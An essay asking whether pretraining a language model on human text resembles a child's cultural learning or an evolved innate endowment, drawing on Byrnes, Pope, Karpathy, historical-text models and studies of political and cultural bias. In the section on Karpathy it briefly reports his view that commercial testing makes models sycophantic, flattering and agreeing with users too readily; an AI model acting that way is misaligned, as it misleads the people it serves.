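# Is pretraining on human text more like cultural learning or like an innate endowment?

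## How a child and a language model each come to have values

A large language model is a computer program that produces text and powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. During post-training, the developers use worked examples and rewards to train the model to behave like an assistant. A child's values also come from more than one source. Evolution supplies drives such as hunger and pain, and other people supply language, manners and morality.

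Pretraining might correspond to a child's upbringing, because the model absorbs what people have written, or to what a child inherits through evolution, because it comes before everything else that happens to the model. The choice between these comparisons matters when trying to make a model kind by rewarding kindness, since a reward could affect a learner that has already had an upbringing quite differently from a newborn. "Values" here means steady tendencies to favour some outcomes and conduct over others, whether or not the learner feels anything.

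### The model: text, then rewards

Most pretraining text comes from the web. In *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers, Barolo (2026) names Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of web pages, as a main source. Developers add computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Dolma, an openly published collection, holds three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than anyone could read in several lifetimes. Common Crawl text makes up 85.3 per cent of it.

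The task itself is simple. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure looks at the token that did come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Over a whole text the penalties add up to

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69; if it gave it one chance in a hundred, about 4.6. The procedure then shifts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. The parameters start at random values and the first predictions are worthless. Nothing in the formula refers to good or bad conduct. A cruel sentence and a kind one cost the same if the model predicts them equally well.

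Predicting text well at this scale takes considerable competence. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, points out that nobody can reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some grasp of multiplication, and that continuing a story means keeping track of what its characters want. It gives an example from a base model, which is a model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. The story opens with Linda asking her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. This ending is a prediction about David, and it is poor evidence that the model itself prefers ambition to friendship, since a different opening could have produced a loyal friend. Marks and colleagues are therefore wary of attributing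 goals to the underlying model, though they think it sensible to attribute them to the characters it writes.

A base model is awkward to talk to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and some facts about the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives two sentences about Bush's time in office and stops. The two models differ partly in presentation. Marks and colleagues describe an older technique in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a new question, and the base model continues in the same manner. Some assistant-like behaviour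 is therefore available before the model is trained with any rewards.

Post-training makes that behaviour dependable. Lambert sets out the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT:

1. Developers continue next-token training on carefully written questions and answers, so the model learns the form of a reply.
2. People compare alternative answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
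3. The model writes many answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (adjusting a learner so that its better-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent) shifts the parameters accordingly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Training on examples pulls the model towards one text, token by token. A reward applies to the whole answer, and it can push the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones. The reward need not depend on anyone's opinion. In a newer kind of post-training, a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Pretraining has usually been a much larger phase than post-training. Lambert reports that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took 2.8 million processor-hours of pretraining and 147,000 of reinforcement learning, though he adds that reinforcement learning's share has grown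 quickly since.

### The child: a learner with a teacher built in

There is no agreed account of how a child's brain does the corresponding job. A useful one for the comparison comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two subsystems. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch. These regions, which he calls the learning subsystem, at first emit signals no more useful than chance, like a network with random parameters, and become useful only through experience. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. The genome lays it out in detail, and it works from birth.

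The steering subsystem runs reflexes and also issues rewards. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes's sketch of where compassion and status-seeking come from, treats "innate drives" as roughly the brain's reward function, which makes eating when hungry good, pain bad, and so on through a long list. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes evolution as having built "a teacher inside the same brain". An animal that learned only from failing to survive or reproduce would learn too late, so the rewards attach to things that help earlier on, such as warmth, play, exploration and bonding. The steering subsystem also directs attention, in humans to faces and voices, where a young squirrel's might favour acorns. As a result, humans end up practising social deception and squirrels end up burying nuts, even though their learning machinery is broadly similar.

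People care a great deal about their colleagues' opinions and their school reports, although a fixed circuit in the brainstem cannot contain the concept of either. Byrnes explains this with a layer of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns which thoughts tend to precede a particular innate reaction, and in time the thought alone can trigger the reaction. For example, babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, which involve a hint of danger but no real threat, and adults laugh at remarks that no baby could follow. If Byrnes is right, culture supplies the concepts, innate drives make people care about them, and the two become connected during learning.

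The *Asterisk* essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where Byrnes would expect evolution to have done its detailed work. This finding supports the claim that the steering subsystem is intricate, but it is much weaker evidence that the cortex starts out useless.

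Many people think the cortex does not learn from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that it contains specialised innate modules, and others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that a newborn's cortex already performs useful functions that evolution gave it. Observations of infants have mostly not settled the matter, partly because even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. The finding that newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue is also disputed, because flashing lights and bursts of music make them stick out their tongues too. Byrnes is confident in the theory chiefly because explanations built on it have turned out well, a reason that should carry less weight with a sceptic.

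The comparison with language models relies on only part of the theory, that children are born with some drives already working. This is compatible with the modular view. It is harder to say whether the wish to be liked is one of those drives or something infants learn because it benefits them.

### The difference in order

A two-year-old learns to say "please" while wanting a biscuit, and very possibly a smile as well. A language model sees the word an immense number of times during pretraining, when it is trained only to predict the next token. By the time a reward model starts scoring its politeness, the language model can already write a polite request, a rude one and an essay on the difference.

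Children and language models both learn by prediction, and Byrnes thinks the cortex builds its whole model of the world that way. But a child's drives are active from the start, as it absorbs a culture, whereas a model absorbs text first and is trained with rewards afterwards. The child's drives also influence what it attends to, and hence what it has to learn from, while developers choose a model's text in advance.

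Developers don't have to work in this order, and some have tried others. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model to score the pretraining text and taught the language model to predict tokens given their scores. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction. That is some evidence that timing matters, although the scores labelled text people had written and did not reward the model for its own behaviour.

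*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the child's situation. The team, working at Meta, had a small model of 1.4 billion parameters continue documents 128 tokens at a time. A finished language model acted as judge, comparing each attempt with the original passage and a rewritten one, and the small model learned from these judgements. When training started from random parameters, safety was 14.4 per cent better in relative terms than after standard pretraining, and the model's win rate for quality rose by 31.1 percentage points. The process still differs from infancy in two ways. The model's early attempts were too poor to be worth rewarding, so training relied at first on the original and rewritten passages. The judge had also been through pretraining and post-training, whereas a baby's brainstem has not learned from any text.

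A reward during pretraining need not be social. *RLP* (2025) describes rewarding a model for reasoning that helps it predict the text that follows, regardless of how anyone fares or what anyone thinks of the model. However, the same paper calls next-token prediction the standard and still dominant objective, and Tan and colleagues call pretraining followed by post-training the classical paradigm, so this is the order to compare with a child's.

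### What "innate" can mean

People who liken pretraining to evolution are saying that it makes something innate, and the word covers at least three different things.

An innate endowment can mean built-in knowledge. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. Mice don't have to learn this response from experience, which would often be fatal. Pinker and the other modular theorists think the human cortex also has a good deal of innate content.

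An innate endowment can also mean a built-in way of learning: the rules for changing connections, the large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns. These make some patterns easier to learn than others without containing any of the patterns. Byrnes stresses that a cortex that learns from scratch still has all of this, so it is not a blank slate.

An innate endowment can also mean built-in rewards, which determine what counts as success but leave the learner to find out how to achieve it. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to recognize a good song but not to produce one, and learns to sing by trial and error. The finished song is innate in an ordinary sense of the word, although the bird had to learn it.

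Engineers choose a language model's architecture and learning rule before training starts, when its parameters are random and contain no knowledge. Pretraining then adds a vast amount of knowledge and may also change how readily the model learns later. It does not give the model a reward that keeps training it, as hunger keeps training a child. Calling pretraining "innate" could therefore be accurate for knowledge but not for rewards.

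### Rewards for empathy and for approval

Two of the rewards that developers might add after pretraining have obvious counterparts in childhood. An empathy-style reward increases when someone else fares or feels better. For example, a girl who gives her crying brother her own toy is rewarded when he cheers up, even if he never learns where the toy came from. An approval-style reward increases when someone else approves of what the learner does, as when a boy clears the table in front of his father and is rewarded by hearing "well done".

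Byrnes uses an imaginary acquaintance, Ahmed, to distinguish compassion from the drive to feel liked. Compassion amounts to wanting Ahmed to feel pleasure, and the drive to feel liked amounts to wanting Ahmed to feel pleasure when thinking about *me*. Byrnes later named these Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He traces both to a single brain circuit, but describes that part of the theory as speculative. The two rewards often favour the same act, but an anonymous gift earns no approval, and flattery can earn plenty without doing its target any good. The reward model in standard post-training belongs with Approval Reward, because it learns from people's judgments of answers and has no independent information about whether an answer left anybody better off.

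How we should expect either reward to affect a pretrained model depends on what pretraining has already done, which can be interpreted in three ways. On the cultural-learning reading, pretraining corresponds to the years in which a child takes in language, skills, norms and values from other people, so later rewards act on a learner that already has a culture. On the evolved-prior reading, pretraining corresponds to what evolution gives a newborn, and post-training corresponds to childhood. On the third reading, pretraining has no counterpart in a child's development, so neither comparison reliably predicts what the rewards will do.

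## The case that pretraining is like a child's cultural learning

People who liken pretraining to an upbringing start from the fact that both supply content that was absent at the start. A baby born in Seoul and adopted by a Polish family grows up speaking Polish, with Polish table manners and many Polish opinions, none of which the baby had at birth. A language model's random starting parameters don't contain these things either, and pretraining on Polish text puts them there, at least as they appear in writing. Evolution does not give a newborn a language, a religion or a view on whether married women should have jobs, and a model picks up all of these from its text.

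### Human learning as the closer comparison

Another argument, from the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope, concerns how the learning happens. Pope thinks AI training should be compared with what happens in one person's lifetime, which he abbreviates as "human learning -> human values", rather than with evolution. He was replying to a well-known argument for pessimism about AI. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting other things and inventing contraception, and pessimists argue that AI training could go wrong in the same way.

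Pope's main reason is that evolution shapes a mind very indirectly. It changes genes, the genes specify the brain's learning machinery and its rewards, and the person's thoughts and wants then develop as that machinery learns from experience. A person's own learning changes the connections in the brain directly, just as training changes a language model's parameters. The genome is also much smaller than a large language model. It has about three billion letters, which have to specify a whole body, while Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Pope expects the number of adjustable parts to matter a great deal to how a system learns, so he would compare large systems with other large systems. He adds that once we know how a person learns, what they find rewarding and what has happened to them, we can learn nothing more about their values from evolution.

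Pope also argues that human learning is better evidence than evolution about how an AI's values will turn out. Humans evolved once, long ago, under conditions we know poorly, whereas billions of people have grown up and anyone can watch it happen. Evolution also could not make our ancestors care about genetic fitness itself, because none of them had the concept. People come to value things they can already think about, such as dogs. A pretrained model is trained on a great deal of text about kindness and honesty before anyone rewards it for either, so it is well placed to come to value them. Pope once gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in his forecasts of AI values, and evolution about 4 per cent. He later moved a good deal of weight to current results in machine learning.

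Byrnes had already made much the same case against the evolution analogy, in more detail, and he is also the main critic of the cultural reading. These two positions are compatible because Pope compares all of AI training with all of a person's learning, and both include rewards. Pretraining has the learning process and the rich environment but not the drives. Pope's argument therefore counts against evolution as a model of how pretraining works, but leaves open whether learning without drives is much like growing up.

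### Models and the cultures that wrote their text

If pretraining resembles an upbringing, a model's values should resemble those of the people who wrote its corpus. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue et al., 2023) compared language models' responses to psychological tests with data from people in many countries. The models responded most like people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and the resemblance weakened with cultural distance from those societies (r = −.70). This fits the prediction, because people in WEIRD countries write a disproportionate share of the English-language web.

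Those models are long out of date, but newer ones lean the same way. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) scored five models and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the most WEIRD, while BLOOM, which had extensive multilingual training, was the least. The Economist has since given 25 frontier models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that has mapped moral beliefs in about 100 countries since 1981. According to Tunguz, a venture capitalist who wrote about the results, most of the models fell in the half of the map that represents self-expression and individualism. Tunguz was surprised at how far apart they were.

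None of this isolates pretraining. Most of these models had been through post-training as well, and a company's raters and guidelines could push a chatbot towards secular individualism by themselves. It is more informative to examine base models alongside the text that went into them, and Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for politics. They chose three models whose corpora are public and don't overlap, and sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each pretraining dataset. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they computed the corpus's stance as

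(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents supporting the policy and O the number opposing it. They then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, collecting 2,160 answers to each across different wordings and repeated samples. The stances of the corpora and of the models correlated at 0.88, and most of the base models already showed the relationship.

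Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by at least 1.66 to 1. Language models classified the documents, but their mistakes are unlikely to have created the imbalance. On news articles that people had labelled, the models missed more of the left-leaning ones than of the right-leaning ones.

So political opinions seem to enter a model with its text, before any reward. The study says less about whether different text would have produced different opinions, because the corpora took very similar stances and eight issues are not many to correlate over. That similarity also makes The Economist's result harder to explain. If companies train on broadly similar web text and their models still end up far apart, something else is separating them, and post-training is the obvious candidate. (The companies mostly don't publish their corpora, so this is partly a guess.)

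Comparisons across countries and languages give less clear evidence. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly three open models represent 43 countries with how similarly people in those countries answer the World Values Survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations were .34 for Llama, .28 for Gemma and .52 for Qwen. Geographical distance alone gives .25, which is not much lower than the results for Llama and Gemma. A model can also learn that Danes and Swedes are alike without having a Dane's values.

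In *Clash of Languages* (2026), the position that a model treats as politically neutral shifted with the language of the prompt, across 16 languages and 14 topics. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together, or in the opposite order, on another. Groups of languages with similar profiles also did not match the civilisations into which the political scientist Samuel Huntington divided the world. These results do not fit a simple version of the cultural reading, in which each language brings its speakers' outlook with it. A child in Chengdu learns Chinese from a few dozen people who mostly share a way of life, whereas a model's Chinese text comes from anyone who writes in Chinese, so there is no particular reason for the mixture to match any one community.

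### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also restrict a corpus by date. Several groups have trained models from scratch on historical text alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists some with cut-offs from 1875 to 1930. One of the largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from 1930 or earlier, including books, newspapers, patents and case law.

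Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used talkie in *Time Machine Experiments* to study how people today picture the past, which required knowing talkie's moral verdicts. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences without moral vocabulary, including one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. They sampled 25 completions of each sentence and took the most common verdict as the model's position. Talkie and GPT-5.5, a current model, gave opposite verdicts on ten of twelve topics, including contraception, same-sex relations and women in high political office. Talkie completed the sentence about marriage between people of different races with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

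Ten out of twelve is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers wanted contested topics, and drew four of the twelve from a pool ranked by how far public opinion had moved. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a position in 94 of 300 draws, so they restricted it to two options. They also compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available Gallup polls on eight of the topics, and the verdicts matched the majority on five. Random guessing would match at least five more than a third of the time. But the polls were taken after talkie's cut-off, some of them decades after, so a poor match is not strong evidence against the result.

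It is also unclear whether pretraining alone produced the verdicts. One appendix describes the talkie system in the experiment as instruction-tuned, meaning post-trained to follow requests, but another states that the historical model has no instruction tuning. If it was the tuned version, it was trained on examples from old reference works such as etiquette manuals, then with rewards from a language-model judge, according to the notes to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. A present-day judge would probably have pulled the model towards present-day attitudes, if it affected the model's attitudes at all. The developers have also released a modern twin, with the same architecture and training compute, for comparison with the vintage model. Testing the twin on the twelve sentences would give a much fairer comparison than testing GPT-5.5.

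Other historical models provide similar evidence, but with less measurement. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained two small models on Polish text from before 1918 and prompted them with a phrase of the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia". Both continued it as a newspaper column, and the smaller one produced the period's hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger one wrote a birth notice. The prejudice appeared when the prompt named the topic, which is a weaker finding than prejudice that appears regardless of topic. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that a Classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, but this is an ethical caution rather than a test result. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), the word "progress" lies close to "conquest", "empire" and "missionary" in a nineteenth-century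 model, and close to "improvement" and "invention" in a modern one.

Models seem to take on the outlook of the period they are trained on, or at least the outlook of its published writing. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds of the people who wrote them. A child in 1930 also heard many things that nobody published, which could be kinder or worse than what the newspapers printed.

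People in 1930 had practically the same genes as people today, so the difference between their typical views on interracial marriage and ours must be cultural, and talkie seems to have acquired some of that difference from text. This is about the best evidence there is for the cultural reading. It cannot show that pretraining is only like cultural learning, because people with human drives wrote every corpus, old or new. If compassion and the wish for approval influence nearly everything people write, training on text from a different period won't reveal that influence.

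### How much of morality is left for culture to supply

The cultural reading is stronger if little human morality is innate. In that case a child and a model get their morality from roughly the same source, other people, and the lack of drives in pretraining matters less. If most of morality is innate, a model could learn everything people have written about cruelty and still lack whatever makes people mind it.

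The psychologist Cecilia Heyes holds a view close to the first of these positions. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* summarises her view that evolution gives a child a small starter kit of social motivation and tolerance, some unspecific biases in attention, and general-purpose learning such as forming associations. Imitation, language and mindreading (working out what other people think and want) then develop through culture. Heyes therefore holds that culture supplies many of the abilities we use to learn from one another, as well as much of what we learn.

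That suits the comparison with pretraining, because pretraining is roughly a general learning rule applied to a great deal of human output. After pretraining, models can keep track of what a character in a story secretly wants. But even on Heyes's account, the child's starter kit includes social motivation, which gives the child a reason to attend to people from the start. A model with random parameters has no such motivation.

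The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, a co-author of *Which Humans?*, thinks evolution supplies more. In his view, people inherit tendencies to copy some individuals more than others, based on cues such as prestige, success, sex and age, and are genetically disposed to follow norms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement* itself proposes that norms first spread because approval and disapproval work as reward and punishment, which requires no specialised machinery. A scolding teaches a child to leave a mushroom alone with far less harm than eating it would. A farmer's child who plants corn carelessly gets scolded right away, long before the harvest could reveal the mistake.

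If this is right, it supports Heyes against Henrich, but it is a problem for the view that pretraining is like cultural learning. The child in these examples learns from how people react to what the child does. Pretraining text includes many descriptions of children being scolded, but nobody scolds the model for anything it does.

Studies of infants test more directly what is innate. In a well-known experiment, babies watched one character help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and they preferred the helper. If infants have this preference in their first year, culture has had little time to teach it. Later attempts to repeat the result were mixed. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a large, preregistered replication by the ManyBabies consortium (corrected in 2025), tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and included 567 of them, aged between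 5.5 and 10.5 months, in the analysis. Overall, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop.

This removes one of the best-known supports for an inborn moral sense, and to that extent helps the cultural reading. It weakens the idea of innate social drives much less. Byrnes's theory does not depend on six-month-olds preferring one character on a hill to another, and an innate drive can also mature late, as sexual drives do.

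### Children choose whom to learn from

Byrnes's objection to the cultural reading came up in the comments on his post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. In the post, he had argued that a person facing a morally unfamiliar case keeps consulting innate social instincts until they feel some way about it. An AI that merely has the concept of "human flourishing" marked as desirable would lack those instincts and might extend the concept in ways we would find bizarre.

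A commenter doubted this, pointing out that Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases. Its moral intuitions presumably come from a mixture of similar cases in the pretraining text, people's discussions of morality, and later training on Anthropic's written principles. The commenter also thought that people learn much of the morality we would want an AI to have from their culture, by predicting the world around them. Very large numbers of people with normal instincts lived comfortably with slavery, though the commenter overstated this in saying that for most of history almost nobody objected, despite seeing slaves suffer every day. Utilitarian concern for distant strangers came later, partly through explicit reasoning, and some people have now absorbed it so thoroughly that it is a gut feeling.

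Byrnes agreed with a good part of this. He thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate human data, and he accepts that they absorb culture by learning to predict it. But he denies that people absorb it that way. He replied that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they absorb only some of it, in some circumstances, especially preferring the habits of those they regard as high-status. He also thinks that new moral ideas depend on old motives. Concern for distant strangers draws on compassion, and other movements draw on spite or righteous indignation, but nobody has started a movement about something that engages no such motive, such as whether trees have an even number of leaves.

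Children are selective about whom they imitate. A twelve-year-old may listen all day to her teacher, her grandmother and an older girl she admires, and come home talking like the older girl. She could probably do a good impression of the teacher, but she doesn't want to be like him. The pretraining objective has no term for admiration, so a model has to predict all three equally well.

Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, distinguishes knowing a norm from internalising it, which means coming to follow it as an end in itself. A scholar can know the rules of Spartan society thoroughly and have no motivation to live by them. Kelly considers several possible sources of this motivation, including emotions such as anger and disgust, an early-emerging urge to imitate, and a basic motive specific to norms. Pretraining doesn't obviously supply any of them. On Byrnes's view, it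 may leave a model like the scholar, able to describe every culture's norms but not motivated to follow them.

A defender can reply that some of the choosing happens before the text reaches the model. People quote, reprint and discuss those they admire, and developers favour text they consider good. The developers of OLMo 3, one of the models that Ceron and colleagues studied, reserved a tenth of the pretraining computation for a smaller and more carefully filtered collection. This weakens the contrast only slightly, because the filters select whole documents. A well-written novel still contains its villain's lines, and the model is trained to predict them as accurately as the hero's.

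A better reply is that a model may not need the motive the scholar lacks. It writes by continuing in the manner of its training text, so what it has learned about people's conduct shows up in its own output. Talkie did not have to want to fit in with 1930 to produce the period's verdicts. But values, in the sense used here, are steady tendencies, and a base model's tendencies can change depending on how a story opens. A narrow corpus might make them steadier, since a model trained only on old text has few alternatives to draw on, a little like a child who has never left the village. Most commercial models train on text from many cultures and periods, so they have many more alternatives.

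The defender can also point out that people pick up a lot of culture without caring about it, such as advertising jingles or the political views of a relative they dislike. They often get through an unfamiliar social occasion by guessing what someone like them would do. Byrnes also thinks the cortex learns by prediction, so prediction probably accounts for much of what people know about their culture. The disagreement is mainly over how they come to care about some of it.

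Historical models could help with that part. Many people born before 1930 changed their minds about interracial marriage after hearing arguments and getting to know couples. The commenter's position would be more plausible if talkie's verdicts shifted in a similar way when researchers gave it the same arguments and testimony, and if the shift held on questions the arguments had not mentioned. Researchers would have to rule out the possibility that the model was only continuing in the style of its latest prompt.

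## The case that pretraining is like an evolved prior

A baby is born with working senses, a roughly wired brain, and drives such as hunger, whereas a language model begins pretraining with random parameters and can do nothing useful. People who compare pretraining to evolution think that pretraining, like evolution, makes the learner competent enough for later training to work.

### Rewards need something to work on

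The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave this view its slogan in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), where he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". He was responding to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, who had criticized language models as the wrong approach on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Sutton would rather build what Alan Turing called a "child machine", which acts in the world, receives rewards and never stops learning. It would skip the stage of imitating web pages. Animals seem to prove that such a learner is possible.

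Karpathy doubts that animals prove intelligence can be learned from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of being born. If it had to learn this by reinforcement learning alone, it would start by twitching its muscles at random and make little progress. He concludes that evolution has stored a "powerful initialization" in the zebra's DNA, and that much of what looks like learning in animals is either maturation or the fine-tuning of something already there. AI networks have billions of parameters, which also need a rich source of information. Nobody will re-run evolution to supply it, but internet documents are plentiful. Pretraining a network to predict them sets its parameters well enough that reinforcement learning can improve them.

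Suppose an agent has to make ten correct choices in a row, with a hundred options each time, and earns a reward only if it gets them all right. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, and until then it has no reward to learn from. If pretraining has raised its chance of choosing correctly to one half at each step, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

Karpathy has seen the first situation in practice. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel from the same month as the essay, he describes working at OpenAI on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It acted haphazardly, rarely earned a reward and never worked. Developers now train agents for the same job by starting from a language model. Tan and colleagues had a milder form of the problem with the small model they trained with rewards from the start.

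Sutton's side can point to Go as a counterexample. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and its successor AlphaZero beat it without seeing any. Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed world. A beginner at Go can also learn from its first games, because even two players who move at random will finish a game and one of them will win. Few of the tasks people give an assistant can be completed by acting at random.

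So Karpathy is probably right that a learner of this size needs a start before rewards can do much. This doesn't show that the start resembles evolution, because schooling can provide one too. Nobody could train a four-year-old as a surgeon by rewarding good outcomes, and such training becomes possible twenty years later mostly because of culture. A better point in Karpathy's favour is that schooling never has to begin with a random network. Even Byrnes, who thinks the cortex starts out useless, says newborns have reflexes, drives and a wiring plan. Pretraining does begin with a random network, so its text or later training must supply whatever evolution gives a child, or the model must do without it.

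The zebra is an awkward comparison for a human baby, who takes about a year to walk. Patel also objected that evolution passes on a way of learning rather than knowledge, and *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) makes the same distinction for language. Some researchers are trying to add a separate training stage that plays evolution's role. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search for programs that generate training material for a model to use before it sees any human text. If that became standard, pretraining on text would come second and would look more like cultural learning.

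### Why Karpathy calls the result a ghost

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", but he denies that it produces anything like an animal. He calls language models ghosts, meaning imperfect replicas of people distilled from human documents.

One of Karpathy's reasons is that he agrees with Sutton that animals do not learn the way the models do. At every step of pretraining, the training procedure pushes the model towards one particular token. Animals watch one another, but no animal operates another's muscles for it. The closest case Karpathy can think of is a parent who holds a child's hand to guide a spoon, and even then he is not sure that the child's brain learns from the guided movement.

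Karpathy's other reason is that the two processes select for different things. In *The space of minds*, a follow-up from November 2025, he writes that animals have to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, and that natural selection has given them fear, anger, disgust and strong drives for status and reproduction. Social animals also use a lot of brainpower to keep track of friends and enemies. A language model gets most of its training signal from imitating human text. Developers then add rewards for completing tasks, and companies choose between versions partly by testing which one keeps users coming back. Karpathy thinks this last pressure makes models sycophantic, so that they flatter users and agree with them too readily. He describes models as products of "commercial evolution" much more than of biological evolution.

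This list matters more than the zebra example for comparing values. The drives on it all belong to the animal. The nearest counterparts Karpathy gives for the model are tendencies to chase task rewards and upvotes, which come from post-training and product testing. Pretraining contributes the ability to imitate almost anyone. His comparison with evolution is therefore mostly about competence, and gives no reason to expect pretraining to supply anything like an innate drive for compassion or approval.

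He thinks developers may be able to make their ghosts more like animals over time, but the two may also stay as different as planes and birds.

### Training as literal evolution

Karpathy uses evolution as an analogy. The linguists van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro argue in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026) that training a language model is literally a kind of evolution, and that calling it learning is a mistake.

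Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro dispute an argument about how children acquire grammar. Dutch speakers can shorten "dat is goed" (that is good) to "das goed", but they cannot shorten "dat is" in "ik weet wat dat is" (I know what that is). Children get this right without their parents teaching them the difference. Noam Chomsky took facts like this as evidence that children have an innate universal grammar, which matures when they hear people talk. Critics such as Steven Piantadosi reply that language models master grammar without any innate grammar, so children could too. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro answer that this would follow only if the models had learned their grammar. If the models evolved it, their success doesn't show how children acquire theirs.

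The essay matches the parts of training to the parts of evolution. The variation comes from the random starting parameters and the small changes made at each training step. The environment is a fixed archive of human writing, and a configuration of parameters survives if it predicts that writing well. The timescale is also long, at least when measured in reading time. A person would need about 2,855 years of non-stop reading to get through the training text of GPT-3, a 2020 model (the linguists got this figure from ChatGPT).

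Evolution's blindness is a weaker objection to the comparison than one might think. Mutations occur whether or not they help, while training calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose parameters mutate at random, with a rule for which mutations to keep. It proves that when the mutations are very small, this process is equivalent to gradient descent, the standard training method, with added random noise that cancels out when averaged over many runs.

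That result is good support for calling training a form of evolution, but it applies to any network trained by gradient descent, for any purpose and at any stage, so it cannot give pretraining a special connection with evolution. If the brain's learning rule resembled gradient descent, the same reasoning would make a child's piano lessons a form of evolution. Pope's objection that evolution shapes minds indirectly also applies, because the mutations in the equivalence act directly on the network's connections, while biological mutations act on genes.

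The essay calls the model's architecture a "digital genome" because it limits what the model can learn, roughly as universal grammar is supposed to limit which languages a child can learn. But engineers fix the architecture before pretraining starts, so if the architecture is the genome, pretraining corresponds to a child's development. A supporter of the cultural reading could accept this part of the essay.

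Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose two tests. If training has given models something like universal grammar, a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from little data, and struggle as people do with an artificial language that breaks the rules of human grammar. The second test uses constructions so rare that even trillions of words would hardly contain an example, though native speakers have clear intuitions about some of them. Success on this test would show that a model had gone beyond memorised patterns. The first test would be harder to interpret, because someone who had studied two hundred languages would also learn another more easily if it resembled them, and nobody would call that knowledge innate.

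Their essay agrees with Karpathy that training on text leaves out evolution's contribution to motives. They write that evolution in a physical world produced creatures with goals because goals helped them survive, whereas a model trained on prediction has no survival instinct or desires. They also claim, with little argument, that models cannot have genuine purposes at all. Their narrower point, that next-token prediction does not select for wanting anything in particular, is easier to accept.

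### Between evolution and childhood

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that pretraining is "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution". He noted that models need far more words than people do, and suggested that people manage with less because they get many of their priors from evolution. A newborn's brain already has regions connected to the right inputs and outputs, whereas a model's parameters "literally start as random weights".

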